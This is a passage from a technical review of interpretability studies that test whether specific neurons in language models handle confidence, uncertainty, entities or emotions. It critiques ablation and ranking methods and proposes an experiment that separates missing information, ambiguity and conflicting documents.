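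The effect should also be larger than that of neurons the same procedure picks for another label. Suppose researchers rank neurons by the gradient of some output multiplied by the difference in each neuron's activation between two prompts. This product estimates how much a neuron can change the output, so the top neurons will tend to have large effects whatever behaviour the researchers chose, even if influence is scattered over the network at random. Finding a larger effect than random neurons have then mostly confirms that the ranking worked. A better control is to repeat the ranking for an unrelated behaviour and intervene on the top neurons from that ranking.

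A defender of gradient rankings can reply that they usefully show how few neurons are enough to produce a behaviour. This was Arora and colleagues' main claim about subject-verb agreement, and the objection does little to weaken it. The objection matters more when researchers name one of the top neurons. The name then needs support from evidence the ranking did not use, such as a correct prediction of when the neuron will be active in new text.

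In GPT-2 Small, token frequency neurons fail the comparison with neurons picked for another label. Entropy neurons had a larger effect than they did, even on the distance between the model's output distribution and the token frequency distribution.

Changing the neuron should have little effect on the model's other behaviour. Without this check, researchers may name a general-purpose neuron after the one task they tested. For example, a neuron that helps the model read any question would also affect its answers to ambiguous questions.

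Tracing the path from a neuron's weights to the model's output helps avoid naming the neuron after an indirect effect. For example, a neuron that makes answers longer may also increase the number of hedging words, only because longer answers contain more words. Counting hedging words before and after ablating the neuron would not reveal that length is the cause, but following the neuron's output through the later layers might.

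The result should hold for other prompts and other models. If it depends on one prompt template, it may reflect the template's wording. A result that holds in only one model can still be true of that model, but it doesn't support a claim about language models in general.

Finally, researchers should rule out rival descriptions of the neuron by testing inputs for which those descriptions imply different results. Two descriptions can fit every result so far and still differ on an input that nobody has tried.

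The name determines how many of these criteria a neuron has to meet. A neuron can be called an "entropy neuron" without detecting anything, but one said to regulate confidence has to act at the right times.

### Entity cells

One of the strongest recent claims about single neurons concerns people and places rather than uncertainty. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for "entity cells", MLP neurons that each give a model access to what it knows about one entity, such as Barack Obama. The term echoes the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one person.

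They took 200 popular entities and wrote prompts about each, such as "The origin of Donald Trump". At the last token of the name, they recorded how far each neuron's activation was from its average on 399 generic prompts, in standard deviations (*z*). They then scored every neuron in the model by

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

with both taken over the prompts about one entity. A neuron with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1 scores 36, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 3 scores only 12. The top-scoring neuron became the candidate for that entity. The score does not compare entities with one another, so a neuron that responded strongly to every famous name could also have won. If the candidates turn out to be specific to their entities, the scoring formula did not guarantee it.

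In Qwen2.5 7B, 99% of the candidates were in the first six layers. Multiplying the Obama neuron's activation by −3 lowered a score for recall of facts about Obama from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 passed a test that required a substantial loss for the matching entity and no disruption of the model as a whole.

The researchers then tested whether activating an entity's neuron could make the model recall facts about that entity without its name. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the model's state at "X" to an average over many entities and activated one entity's neuron. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when the name was present. With the right neuron, the first token of a correct answer was among the model's top five predictions 63.3% of the time. The figure was 1.8% both with the average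 alone and with a different entity's neuron. The H-neuron experiments lacked this last kind of control, which uses a unit that the same search had picked for another label.

The suppression test is less convincing. Multiplying an activation by −3 reverses and triples the neuron's contribution rather than removing it, and this may push the residual stream to values it never normally takes. In the activation test, the researchers tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the best one. They acknowledge that this can make the results look better than a fixed strength would.

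"Entity" may also be slightly the wrong word, because these neurons may respond to a topic that closely related entities share. The search assigned one neuron to both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, another to both Japan and the Empire of Japan, and another to both Troy and Helen of Troy. A neuron for the word "Madrid" would explain the first pair, but these neurons can't simply be detecting one string of characters, since the search found the same neuron for Paris in several scripts and the same neuron for most misspellings of Barack Obama.

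Yona and colleagues repeated the procedure in six other models, with weaker results in most of them. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 was the exception: it had the same top neuron for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 neurons passed the suppression test. In Qwen3 8B, only 42 entities were left after the researchers required both a successful suppression and a correct answer with the name present. The other families did worse:

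| Model | Neurons that passed suppression | Of these, neurons that passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA 7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

Even in OLMo, suppressing the neuron in the example case also reduced recall of the comparison entity. The search returned a top neuron for each entity in every model, as any ranking would. Only the interventions showed that the name fits well in Qwen2.5 and poorly in Llama 3.1.

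### What training would have to have favoured

Calling a neuron "dedicated" to confidence suggests that it is there because of its effect on confidence, which is a stronger claim than saying it has a causal role. The selected-effect account of function is based on the same idea. The philosopher Larry Wright held that the heart is there because it pumps blood, not because it makes sounds. Cummins objected that Wright had not explained this sense of "because".

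Millikan defines "proper function" as a technical term, not as an analysis of the everyday word. A thing has a proper function if it is a copy, in a broad sense, of earlier things whose effects helped that line of copies survive. The line must also have won out over actual competitors because of those effects. A thing can have several proper functions.

Unlike Cummins's account, Millikan's allows for malfunction. A deaf ear still has the function of hearing, and a healthy part may fail because the conditions it relies on are missing. The two accounts therefore differ on the versions of GPT-2 from which Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation. The entropy neurons in those models kept their large weights but could no longer affect the output. On Cummins's account they have no role in producing the model's confidence, while on Millikan's they may still have that function but be unable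 to perform it.

Gradient descent isn't natural selection, but it also preserves some structures and lets others decay. For entropy neurons, one can work out what it would have to have favoured. Let *s* be the divisor in the final normalisation, *b* the part of the stream in the null space and *u_b* the part of the neuron's output weights in the null space. Treat *s* as the length of the stream vector and the null space as exact. Then *b* can change the loss only by changing *s*, and the average gradient for these weights is

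∂L/∂u_b = E[ n · (∂L/∂s) · b/s ]

where *n* is the neuron's activation and E is an average over the training text. If these weights have settled at a large value, this gradient must cancel the pull of weight decay:

E[ n · (∂L/∂s) · b/s ] = −λ u_b

These weights affect only the divisor, so training favoured them for that effect, unless they are left over from an earlier stage. Nobody has a comparable argument for H-neurons or the other units that researchers found with probes.

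But the average doesn't show which texts provided the benefit. Suppose 1% of training tokens come from repeated passages, and each contributes 200 times as much to this gradient as a token elsewhere. Repeated passages then supply about two-thirds of the total (2 parts against 0.99). In that case, the selected function would more plausibly be restraining overconfident copying than regulating confidence in general. Researchers could measure the actual proportions by computing this product on copies of a model saved during training and sorting the results by type of text.

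A strict reader of Millikan could still deny that neurons have proper functions, because she requires actual competitors and a gradient only estimates how the loss would change if a weight were slightly different. But she intended the definition to cover tools, words and customs as well as organs, which supports a broader reading. Researchers can test whether training favoured a neuron's effect even if that effect isn't a function in Millikan's sense.

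### Confidence, copying or scale

Entropy neurons can be described in at least three ways. They might regulate confidence. Induction heads help to activate them, so they might instead hold back copying from the context. Or they might only set the scale of the logits, with reduced confidence and copying as side effects.

Tighidet and colleagues tested the copying description with prompts that contradict what a model knows, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can copy "Italy", recall "France" from memory or give an answer that matches neither. In each model, the researchers ablated about 6 to 14 last-layer neurons with a low LogitVar and a large share of their output weights in the null space. They compared the result with ablating 100 random sets of the same number of neurons.

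In each of the five models, ablating the entropy neurons changed the source of more answers than ablating a random set did for at least 91% of the random sets. In three of the models, this figure was at least 98%. The researchers conclude that these neurons suppress copying, though the details are less clear. Bracketed figures in the table are averages for the random sets.

| Model | All answers that changed source | "Neither" answers that became copies | Memory answers that became copies |
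|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

The headline transition scores of 2% to 6.2% come from the third column, which covers cases where the model's original answer matched neither source. Switches from memory to copying would be better evidence that the neurons settle a conflict between the two, but in three of the five models these switches were rarer than with random neurons. Mistral shows the opposite pattern to the other four models.

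The scores also leave out answers that moved away from copying. In Llama, about 0.4% of the copied answers stopped being copies after the ablation. Copied answers were by far the largest group, so judging by the rounded figures, more of Llama's answers moved away from copying than towards it.

Some of the effects may be small because of the value used to replace each neuron's activation. The researchers set each neuron to its average over the test prompts, all of which contain a repetition. If a neuron responds to repetition, that average includes most of its response, so the ablation removes little of it. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the neuron's average from before the text began to repeat. The choice of value had a large effect in GPT-2, where 0.3% of answers changed source when the neurons were set to their average and 93.8% when they were set to their most common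 value.

The design does, however, give some evidence about the third description. The models always answered with their most probable token, and changing only the scale of the logits does not change which token that is in Llama and Mistral. It could in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi-1.5 when two tokens are nearly tied, because their final normalisation adds a learned constant after dividing. The changed answers in Llama and Mistral must therefore come from the part of the neurons' output that directly favours some tokens over others. This part is small, but it is enough to change the answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

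The neurons that Tighidet and colleagues chose in Llama may also not be entropy neurons in the original sense. They did not require the neurons to have large weights, and the ones they chose in Llama had smaller output weights than most, so these neurons may barely change the divisor.

A better test would measure probabilities instead of top answers. If the copied token has a probability of 60% and the remembered one has 40%, and ablating the neurons multiplies the logits by 1.5, the copied token rises to about 65%. If the copied token starts at 40% and the remembered one at 60%, the same ablation lowers the copied token to about 35%. A neuron that sets the scale therefore reduces the copied token's probability when that token is ahead and increases it when it is behind. A neuron that specifically suppresses copying would reduce it in both cases.

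On present evidence, "sets the scale of the logits" best describes what the clearest entropy neurons do. Reducing that scale directly lowers confidence. It also reduces copying when the model samples its answers and the copied token is the most likely one. "Regulates confidence" makes the further claim that the neurons are active when the model is overconfident, which Stolfo and colleagues showed for only a few neurons and mostly on repeated text. "Restrains copying" has some support as a description of when the neurons are active, but the conflict experiments don't establish it as their function.

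### Before and after post-training

A neuron that regulates confidence might be expected to contribute to large changes in confidence. Post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant, often leaves the model overconfident. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked whether entropy neurons are responsible for this change.

Du and colleagues compared base and post-trained versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, in five pairs. In each version, they took the quarter of last-layer neurons with the largest weight norms and selected the ten with the lowest LogitVar. Each pair had 8 to 10 of these neurons in common. For the shared neurons, the ratio of weight norm to the logarithm of LogitVar changed by less than 1% of its average in four pairs and by about 2% in the Llama 2 pair. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain the difference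 in confidence.

The result rules out one explanation, that post-training creates a new set of entropy neurons or substantially rewrites the old ones. But the comparison covers only weights, and a neuron's push on the residual stream also depends on its activation. If post-training changed the earlier layers so that a neuron's typical activation fell from 2 to 1, its push would halve even if its output weights stayed the same. Du and colleagues did not measure activations or ablate any neurons. To test the broader conclusion, one could run both versions on the same text, give the entropy neurons in the post-trained model the activations they had in the base model, and measure how much the gap in confidence shrinks.

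The high overlap is also weak evidence that the neurons have a stable function, because post-training may change most weights only slightly. If so, almost any ranking based on weights would return similar neurons before and after.

### Scores for each kind of neuron

In the table below, "yes" means the evidence meets the criterion, "partly" means it does so only for some models or units, or only on a weak test, "no" means the evidence counts against it, and "open" means no result settles the matter. The scores for entity cells are for Qwen2.5 7B, except for stability.

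H-neurons and role-sensitive neurons are both marked "no" for other behaviour. This is because amplifying H-neurons also affected responses to harmful requests, and steering role-sensitive neurons lowered a truthfulness score.

| Criterion | Entropy | Token frequency | Semantic entropy | H-neurons | Ambiguity-encoding | Role-sensitive | Entity cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective on held-out data | Partly | Open | Yes | Yes | Yes | Open | Partly |
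| Effect when ablated within natural range | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Open |
| Effect when activated | Partly | Open | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Larger effect than neurons picked for another label | Open | No | Open | Open | Open | Open | Yes |
| Little effect on other behaviour | Partly | Open | Open | No | Open | No | Partly |
| Traced path from weights to output | Yes | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open |
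| Stable across prompts and models | Partly | Partly | Open | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Rival descriptions excluded | Partly | Open | Open | Open | Open | Open | Partly |

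## What would show that a mechanism serves only one kind of uncertainty

Calling a neuron "ambiguity-encoding" rather than an "uncertainty neuron" implies that it helps the model handle ambiguous questions and plays no comparable part when the model lacks a fact or reads conflicting documents. The studies above can't establish this specificity, because they mostly tested neurons on one kind of uncertainty and compared it with questions the model could answer. To show specificity, researchers need to identify a set of neurons for each of at least two kinds of uncertainty, then measure how each set affects every kind.

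### Four ways to produce the same hedging

Suppose a model hedges about equally often when information is missing, when a question is ambiguous and when two documents conflict. It could have one shared mechanism that responds to all three, such as a signal that no answer stands out. It could have separate detectors that feed a shared output. Each kind of uncertainty could have its own pathway from detection to output. Or the same neurons could contribute to hedging for several kinds of uncertainty, in different amounts.

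These arrangements predict different results when researchers find a set of neurons for each kind, ablate each set and measure hedging on all three kinds:

| Arrangement | Ablating the neurons found for one kind | Ablating neurons close to the output |
|---|---|---|
| One shared mechanism | Hedging falls for all three kinds | Hedging falls for all three kinds |
| Separate detectors, shared output | Hedging falls for that kind only | Hedging falls for all three kinds |
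| Separate pathways | Hedging falls for that kind only | Hedging falls for one kind only |
| Graded mix | Hedging falls most for that kind and less for the others | Hedging falls unequally across kinds |

If the model always hedges with the same words, its pathways for different kinds of uncertainty must merge somewhere, because the unembedding matrix computes the logit of "unsure" in the same way whatever caused the doubt. The experiment can only show how late they merge. A category-specific mechanism can therefore be just one part of a pathway, such as a detector that the model uses only for ambiguity, even if everything after it is shared.

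### Why selectivity and a single ablation are not enough

Research on emotion has the same problem separating anger from disgust as research on uncertainty has separating ambiguity from ignorance. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, looked for neurons specific to each of six emotions in two Llama 3.1 models. For each MLP neuron, they measured how often it was active on dialogues expressing each emotion, scaled the six rates to add up to one, and computed their entropy. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, whose activity was most concentrated on particular emotions.

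A neuron can have low entropy and still respond to more than one emotion. One that is equally active for anger and disgust and silent otherwise has an entropy of 1 bit, well below the maximum of 2.58. In the 8B model, the anger and disgust sets overlapped by 48%.

Lee and colleagues then masked each emotion's neurons in turn and measured how well the model classified all six emotions. In the 8B model, masking the disgust neurons reduced accuracy on disgust from 96.11% to 37.22%. Masking the happiness neurons hardly affected accuracy on happiness, and masking the anger neurons slightly improved accuracy on anger. In the 70B model, masking the disgust neurons hardly affected accuracy on disgust, but masking the surprise neurons reduced accuracy on surprise from 93.17% to 73.83%. The researchers had chosen every set for its selectivity, but selectivity did not predict whether masking a set would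 reduce accuracy on its emotion. They suggest that other neurons sometimes compensate for the masked ones.

*Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) reports a more consistent pattern in three models that take speech as input. Deactivating the neurons for one emotion mainly impaired recognition of that emotion.

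A large effect on the intended category is not enough either, because a shared mechanism would also produce it. Li and Subramani (2026) illustrate this problem in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, which covers five models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they found the attention heads and whole MLP blocks that contributed most to the answers. Ablating these components usually harmed performance on the task more than ablating a random set of the same size and composition, but that alone does not show that the components were specific to the task.

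They then ablated the components they had found for the other tasks, and computed a "specificity gap" for each task *A*:

gap = Δ(A's own circuit, A) − mean of Δ(another task's circuit, A)

Here Δ(S, A) is the drop in accuracy on task *A* after ablating circuit *S*. The average gap was only 0.7 percentage points with one circuit-finding method and 5.4 with another. The circuits were important to their tasks, but most of their components were important to every task.

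Circuits of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, overlapping only between closely related tasks. But they varied between examples. The neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the circuit for any one example, compared with 78–89% for the larger components. A set of neurons could therefore be specific to ambiguity and still be a small part of how the model handles any one ambiguous question.

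*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) ranks claims about mechanisms from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability, an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution and a mechanistic role. In its GPT-2 experiments, ablating the chosen attention heads had a larger effect than ablating matched controls, which supports the claim of an intervention effect. The evidence that this effect was specific to the task was only suggestive (p = 0.078).

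### Four points or twenty

Suppose researchers ablate one set of neurons and find that hedging falls from 99% to 95% in category A and from 60% to 40% in category B. In percentage points, the effect is five times as large in B (20 against 4). But the log-odds of hedging are

log-odds = ln[ p / (1 − p) ]

and they fall by 1.65 in A and only 0.81 in B. The same neurons look specific to B on one scale and to A on the other.

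Log-odds are the natural scale if the model chooses between one token that hedges and one that answers, because the log-odds of hedging equal the hedging token's logit minus the answering token's. A shared mechanism that lowered this difference by 0.81 in both categories would reduce hedging from 60% to 40% in B but only from 99% to about 97.8% in A. A researcher who compared percentages would wrongly conclude that the mechanism is specific to B. If a judge instead decides whether a long answer counts as hedging, nobody knows how the judge's verdicts relate to the logits, so there is no particular reason to prefer log-odds.

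A double dissociation avoids the problem by comparing two interventions within each category. Suppose that ablating set 1 has the effects above, while ablating a different set 2 reduces hedging to 98% in A and 20% in B:

| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 99% | 60% |
| Set 1 ablated | 95% | 40% |
| Set 2 ablated | 98% | 20% |

Set 1 has the larger effect in A, and set 2 has the larger effect in B. Converting the percentages to log-odds, or any other scale that preserves their order, can't change either comparison.

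The pattern also rules out the simplest shared mechanism, a single uncertainty signal that increases hedging in both categories as it gets stronger. If set 1 reduces hedging in A more than set 2 does, it must leave that signal weaker. It should then reduce hedging in B at least as much as set 2 does, but in the table its effect on B is smaller.

Two signals can produce a double dissociation even if both contribute to both categories of uncertainty. If category A depends somewhat more on one signal and category B somewhat more on the other, ablating the first can affect A more while ablating the second affects B more. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence against one shared mechanism, but it doesn't show whether the mechanisms are separate or both contribute to each category in different amounts. The best evidence for a separate mechanism is an ablation that changes hedging in one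 category and has no effect on the others, since zero change is zero on whatever scale hedging is measured. Even this result can mislead when the hedging rate in the other categories is so close to 0% or 100% that a real effect would be too small to see.

Li and Subramani's specificity gap compares interventions within one task, so for any pair of circuits its sign doesn't depend on the scale used to measure effects. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* instead subtracts the effect on a control task from the effect on the target task. The difference averaged 0.139 for the chosen heads and 0.011 for random ones. The random heads are a useful reference, but if they have little effect on either task, we can't use them to tell how much of the chosen heads' difference comes from the scale.

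### Two answers on one scale

The argument against a single signal assumes that both scores rise and fall with it, but the scores can move in opposite directions when a model must choose between two classes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026) discuss this case in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, a study of audio models that use a speaker's description of a picture to judge whether the speaker is cognitively healthy or impaired.

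One study looked for neurons that were active more often for one class of speaker than for the other, and took the top 0.5% of MLP neurons for each class. Ablating the "healthy" set in the model Kimi-Audio changed 88% of its correct "healthy" answers to "impaired", compared with 16% for random sets. This difference doesn't establish that the neurons are specific to healthy speakers, because with only two possible answers, anything that pushes the model towards "impaired" lowers accuracy on healthy speakers and raises it on impaired ones. A set that pushes the other way has the opposite effects, so the two sets can produce a perfect double dissociation even if both only shift a single bias between the two answers.

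Most of the change was in bias. For the four sets with the strongest results, adding the same number to the log-odds of every recording reproduced 61–91% of the mean squared change. The models' ranking of recordings from most to least impaired stayed largely the same.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that, in a study with two classes, evidence of specificity has to come from outside the contrast between the classes, and they supply several such comparisons. Seven of 24 sets of neurons had significantly larger effects than random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. They also compared the eight strongest sets with neurons that were about equally active, and six passed. One of the other two had a smaller effect than the equally active neurons, which pushed the model in the opposite direction.

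They also tested seven of the sets on a different task, identifying the speaker's gender. Six left the gender decisions unchanged, but those decisions would have been hard to change because the models were nearly certain of the speaker's gender. The researchers also measured log-odds, and five of the seven sets had effects within the range of random sets. The reverse test was less clear, because neurons found for gender also shifted decisions about impairment in three of six combinations of model and input type.

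The same problem can arise with more than two classes. Masking disgust neurons could reduce accuracy on disgust just by making the model less likely to use the word "disgust". An experiment on uncertainty would have this problem if it asked the model to label its doubt as "ambiguous" or "unknown". If researchers instead measure how often the model hedges in each category, a general bias towards answering lowers both rates, and the argument against a single signal applies.

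### Dissociations without separate parts

Neuropsychologists have used double dissociations to argue that the brain has separate parts for separate abilities. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, found one in an artificial neural network that had no such parts. The network pronounced written words by way of their meanings. Damage to one set of connections impaired its reading of abstract words more, and damage to another impaired its reading of concrete words more, though neither set served only one type. Concrete words had richer meanings in the network, so the two types relied to different degrees on the same connections. Plaut also found that equally severe damage to the same connections could have quite different effects depending on which individual connections were lost, so a single pair of lesions can mislead.

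A mechanism can also appear specific because of which tasks were tested. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) simulated an early microprocessor running three video games and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing some transistors stopped only one game. Each of these transistors performs a simple operation, such as part of an addition, that happened to be essential to only one of the games tested, so it would be a mistake to call any of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". A neuron that compares two names could similarly appear specific to ambiguity if the ambiguous questions were the only ones tested that required such a comparison.

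One safeguard is to find the neurons on one task and test them on a different task of the same kind. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, using 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they wrote pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers, such as "132 − 129 =" and "130 − 129 =". They scored every MLP neuron by the difference in its activation between the two prompts, multiplied by the gradient of the choice between the two answers. They then took the top 0.1% of neurons from one task and, while the model worked on a prompt from another task, replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on the other prompt in that pair.

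Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they came from different domains. Ablating language neurons reduced accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than 0.5 on tasks from other domains. Ablating the other domains' neurons reduced accuracy on language tasks by about 0.4 points. Comparing the two effects on language tasks avoids the scale problem because the target tasks are the same. Social reasoning was less clearly separate. Ablating its own neurons reduced accuracy by 7.9 points and ablating those of other domains reduced it by 3.7, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.146).

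The size of the effects depended heavily on the method. Giving a neuron its activation from the alternative prompt supplies evidence for the wrong answer, whereas mean ablation only removes evidence for the right one. In Qwen2.5 32B, switching to mean ablation reduced the within-domain effect from 32.9 points to 8.0 for formal reasoning and from 14.9 to 1.8 for physical reasoning. The neurons still affected their own domain more than the others. Specificity also declined as the researchers ablated more neurons. In the same model, the within-domain effect was about 13 times the effect on other domains for the top 0.05% of neurons, but only 2.6 times for the top 5%.

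This is the best available template for testing uncertainty neurons, and it shows that language models can have sets of neurons that are largely specific to one domain. But the domains differ much more than kinds of uncertainty do. Arithmetic and grammar differ in vocabulary, format and the type of answer required, while an ambiguous question and an unanswerable one may differ by a few words and call for the same reply.

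### What the questions and neurons have to match

The kinds of uncertainty are so similar that researchers can easily mistake small differences between the sets of questions for differences between mechanisms. Question length, for example, may explain how well the ambiguity-encoding neurons predicted ambiguity. Similarly, Lee and colleagues' dialogues named emotions explicitly, so a neuron that detected the word "disgusting" could have been misidentified as a disgust neuron.

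Two datasets might differ in subject or format as well as uncertainty, and drawing all the questions from one dataset removes some of these differences. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Feature Rivalry in Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, used this design with PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and Gemma 2 2B. He sampled 20 answers to each question and computed the entropy of their first words, scaled to run from 0 to 1. He then compared 200 questions with an entropy above 0.7 with 200 below 0.5.

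He looked for "rivalry" between pairs of sparse autoencoder features, where one feature tends to be less active when the other is more active. Rivalry was significantly stronger for the high-entropy questions at layers 0 and 12 of the 13 layers tested. When he steered the model at layer 10 along the difference between two rival features, its answer changed on 20% of questions, compared with 14% for a random direction.

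The design leaves several differences between the groups of questions uncontrolled. Harshavardhan calls the high-entropy questions "ambiguous", but high entropy can also come from missing knowledge. The high-entropy group may also contain rarer names, or more questions with many plausible answers. A difference as early as layer 0 suggests that the wording of the questions contributes to it. The steering test counted any change in the answer, whether or not the model's certainty changed. Without a second kind of uncertainty for comparison, the study can't show that rivalry is specific to one kind.

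The categories of questions should also be matched on difficulty and on how often the model hedges before any ablation. If it hedges on about 70% of the questions in every category, comparisons between categories will mostly agree whether the change is measured in percentage points or log-odds, and hedging will have room to rise or fall. Researchers should measure these rates again on new versions of the selected questions, since some will have been selected only because the first measurement happened to fall near 70%.

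A test should compare the chosen neurons with random sets that have the same number of neurons in each layer, and with a second group of sets that also match the chosen neurons in activity. An effect could also come from general damage to the model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes an ablation that made a model so much worse at predicting text that the ablation's specific effects were hard to interpret. The paper recommends varying how much is removed and comparing interventions that damage the model's general performance equally.

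### A test with three kinds of uncertainty

These requirements fit together in one experiment. Every prompt contains two short documents about invented people and asks the same question, "When was John Carter born?" The model can give a year or reply "I am not sure". Only the documents change:

| Kind of uncertainty | Documents in the uncertain version | Documents in the clear version |
|---|---|---|
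| Missing information | Both describe John Carter, and neither gives a birth year | One of them gives his birth year |
| Ambiguity | A painter and an engineer are both called John Carter and have different birth years | The engineer is called Peter Carter |
| Conflict | They give different birth years for the same John Carter | They give the same birth year |

The question, format and possible replies are the same throughout, and the documents can be the same length. Because the people are invented, this version tests uncertainty caused by information missing from the prompt rather than by a failure to recall a fact. Testing recall would require separate questions about real but obscure people.

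Researchers would use half of the prompts to rank the neurons separately for each kind of uncertainty. They would rank them by Han and colleagues' score, applied to the choice between "I am not sure" and a year, and take the same number of top-ranked neurons from each ranking. Neurons that appear in more than one list would go into a separate shared set, a method Li and Subramani used for circuits. Otherwise, neurons close to the output could dominate all three lists and hide the detectors.

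They would then ablate each set on the other half of the prompts, which should use new names, new wording and some questions about facts other than birth years. The main test would replace each neuron's activation with its activation from the clear version of the same prompt. Repeating the test with mean ablation and with sets of several sizes would show whether the result depends on the ablation method or the set size.

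The researchers should write down their predictions before running the test. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) provides an example from another subject. It lists numbered predictions about which tasks an ablation should impair and which it should spare, then tests them with a regression that includes an interaction between ablation and type of task. Here the regression would be

log-odds of hedging = α_c + β_s + γ_sc

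where α_c is the baseline for category *c*, β_s is the average effect of ablating set *s*, and γ_sc is the interaction, meaning any additional effect of that set in that category. If D(s, c) is the fall in log-odds when set *s* is ablated in category *c*, the interaction for sets 1 and 2 and their own categories A and B is

I = [D(1, A) − D(2, A)] + [D(2, B) − D(1, B)]

A double dissociation requires both brackets to be positive, so a positive interaction is necessary but not sufficient. Suppose set 1 lowers the log-odds by 3.0 in A and 1.0 in B, while set 2 lowers them by 1.0 in A and 0.8 in B. The interaction is 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8, but set 1 has the larger effect in both categories and may just be the more powerful set.

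To judge significance, researchers should compare the result with those for many random and activity-matched sets, rather than test it across individual prompts. When Zhao and colleagues tested random sets across prompts, 75–95% came out significant, because any two sets have at least slightly different effects. The lowest p-value that a simple ranking can give is about 0.048 (1/21) with 20 random sets and about 0.005 with 200.

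The table below gives an invented set of results, as falls in log-odds:

| Neurons ablated | Missing information | Ambiguity | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-information set | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Ambiguity set | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Conflict set | 0.1 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Activity-matched sets (average) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The missing-information set passes because it has a large effect on its own category and no more effect on the others than the activity-matched sets have. These near-zero effects are informative because the other two sets do change hedging in those categories. The ambiguity and conflict sets form a double dissociation, since each affects its own category more than the other set does (1.5 against 0.8, and 1.1 against 0.9). But each also has a substantial effect on the other's category, so they fit a graded mix and neither should be named for one kind of uncertainty.

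Researchers need to define "substantial" before the experiment starts. They might, for example, allow a specific set to lower the log-odds of hedging in other categories by at most 0.2 more than the activity-matched sets do. If the whole confidence interval for this difference is above 0.2 in any other category, the claim of specificity is refuted, however large the set's effect on its own category. If the interval includes 0.2, the experiment is too imprecise to decide. The claim is also refuted if another category's neurons reduce hedging in the set's own category as much as the set does.

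## Whether ignorance, ambiguity and error have separate mechanisms

Error and uncertainty don't always occur together in a model, and uncertainty can come from a missing fact or from a question with two meanings. Researchers have looked for mechanisms that separate error from uncertainty, and for mechanisms that separate these two kinds of uncertainty. Of the five main studies, two intervened on whole attention and MLP layers, one on sparse autoencoder features, and two on directions in the residual stream. None intervened on individual MLP neurons, so their results can narrow the search for neurons specific to one kind of uncertainty but can't show that such neurons exist.

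### Answers and confidence depend on the same layers

In *SCIURus*, Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether the parts of a model that produce an answer also produce its confidence in that answer. They studied eight Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, using five datasets that mostly tested factual recall (TriviaQA, WebQuestions, CounterFact, MMLU and ARC).

To measure confidence, the researchers sampled 32 answers to each question and trained a probe to predict the share that were correct. The probe's input was the model's state after the last layer, at the last token of the question. They then intervened on the model and compared two outcomes, the probability of a correct answer (*m*) and the probe's output (*p*).

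One experiment used causal tracing on 100 CounterFact questions, such as "What is the religion of Abdullah Ahmad Badawi?" The researchers first ran the model normally. They ran it again with the name's input vectors set to zero, which left the model unable to tell whom the question was about. They then repeated this corrupted run many times, each time restoring the model's normal state at one layer and token position. If answers and confidence depend on the same locations, each restoration should recover the same proportion of both:

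(m_restored − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted) = (p_restored − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted)

Suppose the corruption lowers *m* from 0.9 to 0.1 and *p* from 0.7 to 0.3. If a restoration brings *m* back to 0.5, it has recovered half of the loss in *m*, so *p* should also recover half of its loss and rise to 0.5. In most cases, this prediction explained more than 60% of the variation in *m*. On almost every question, it also did better than the same prediction with the locations shuffled.

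The researchers also zeroed the output of one attention or MLP layer at a time. They predicted that accuracy would fall by as much as the probe's output changed. This prediction explained a median of 33% of the variation. In 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset, it did better than a prediction made with the layers shuffled.

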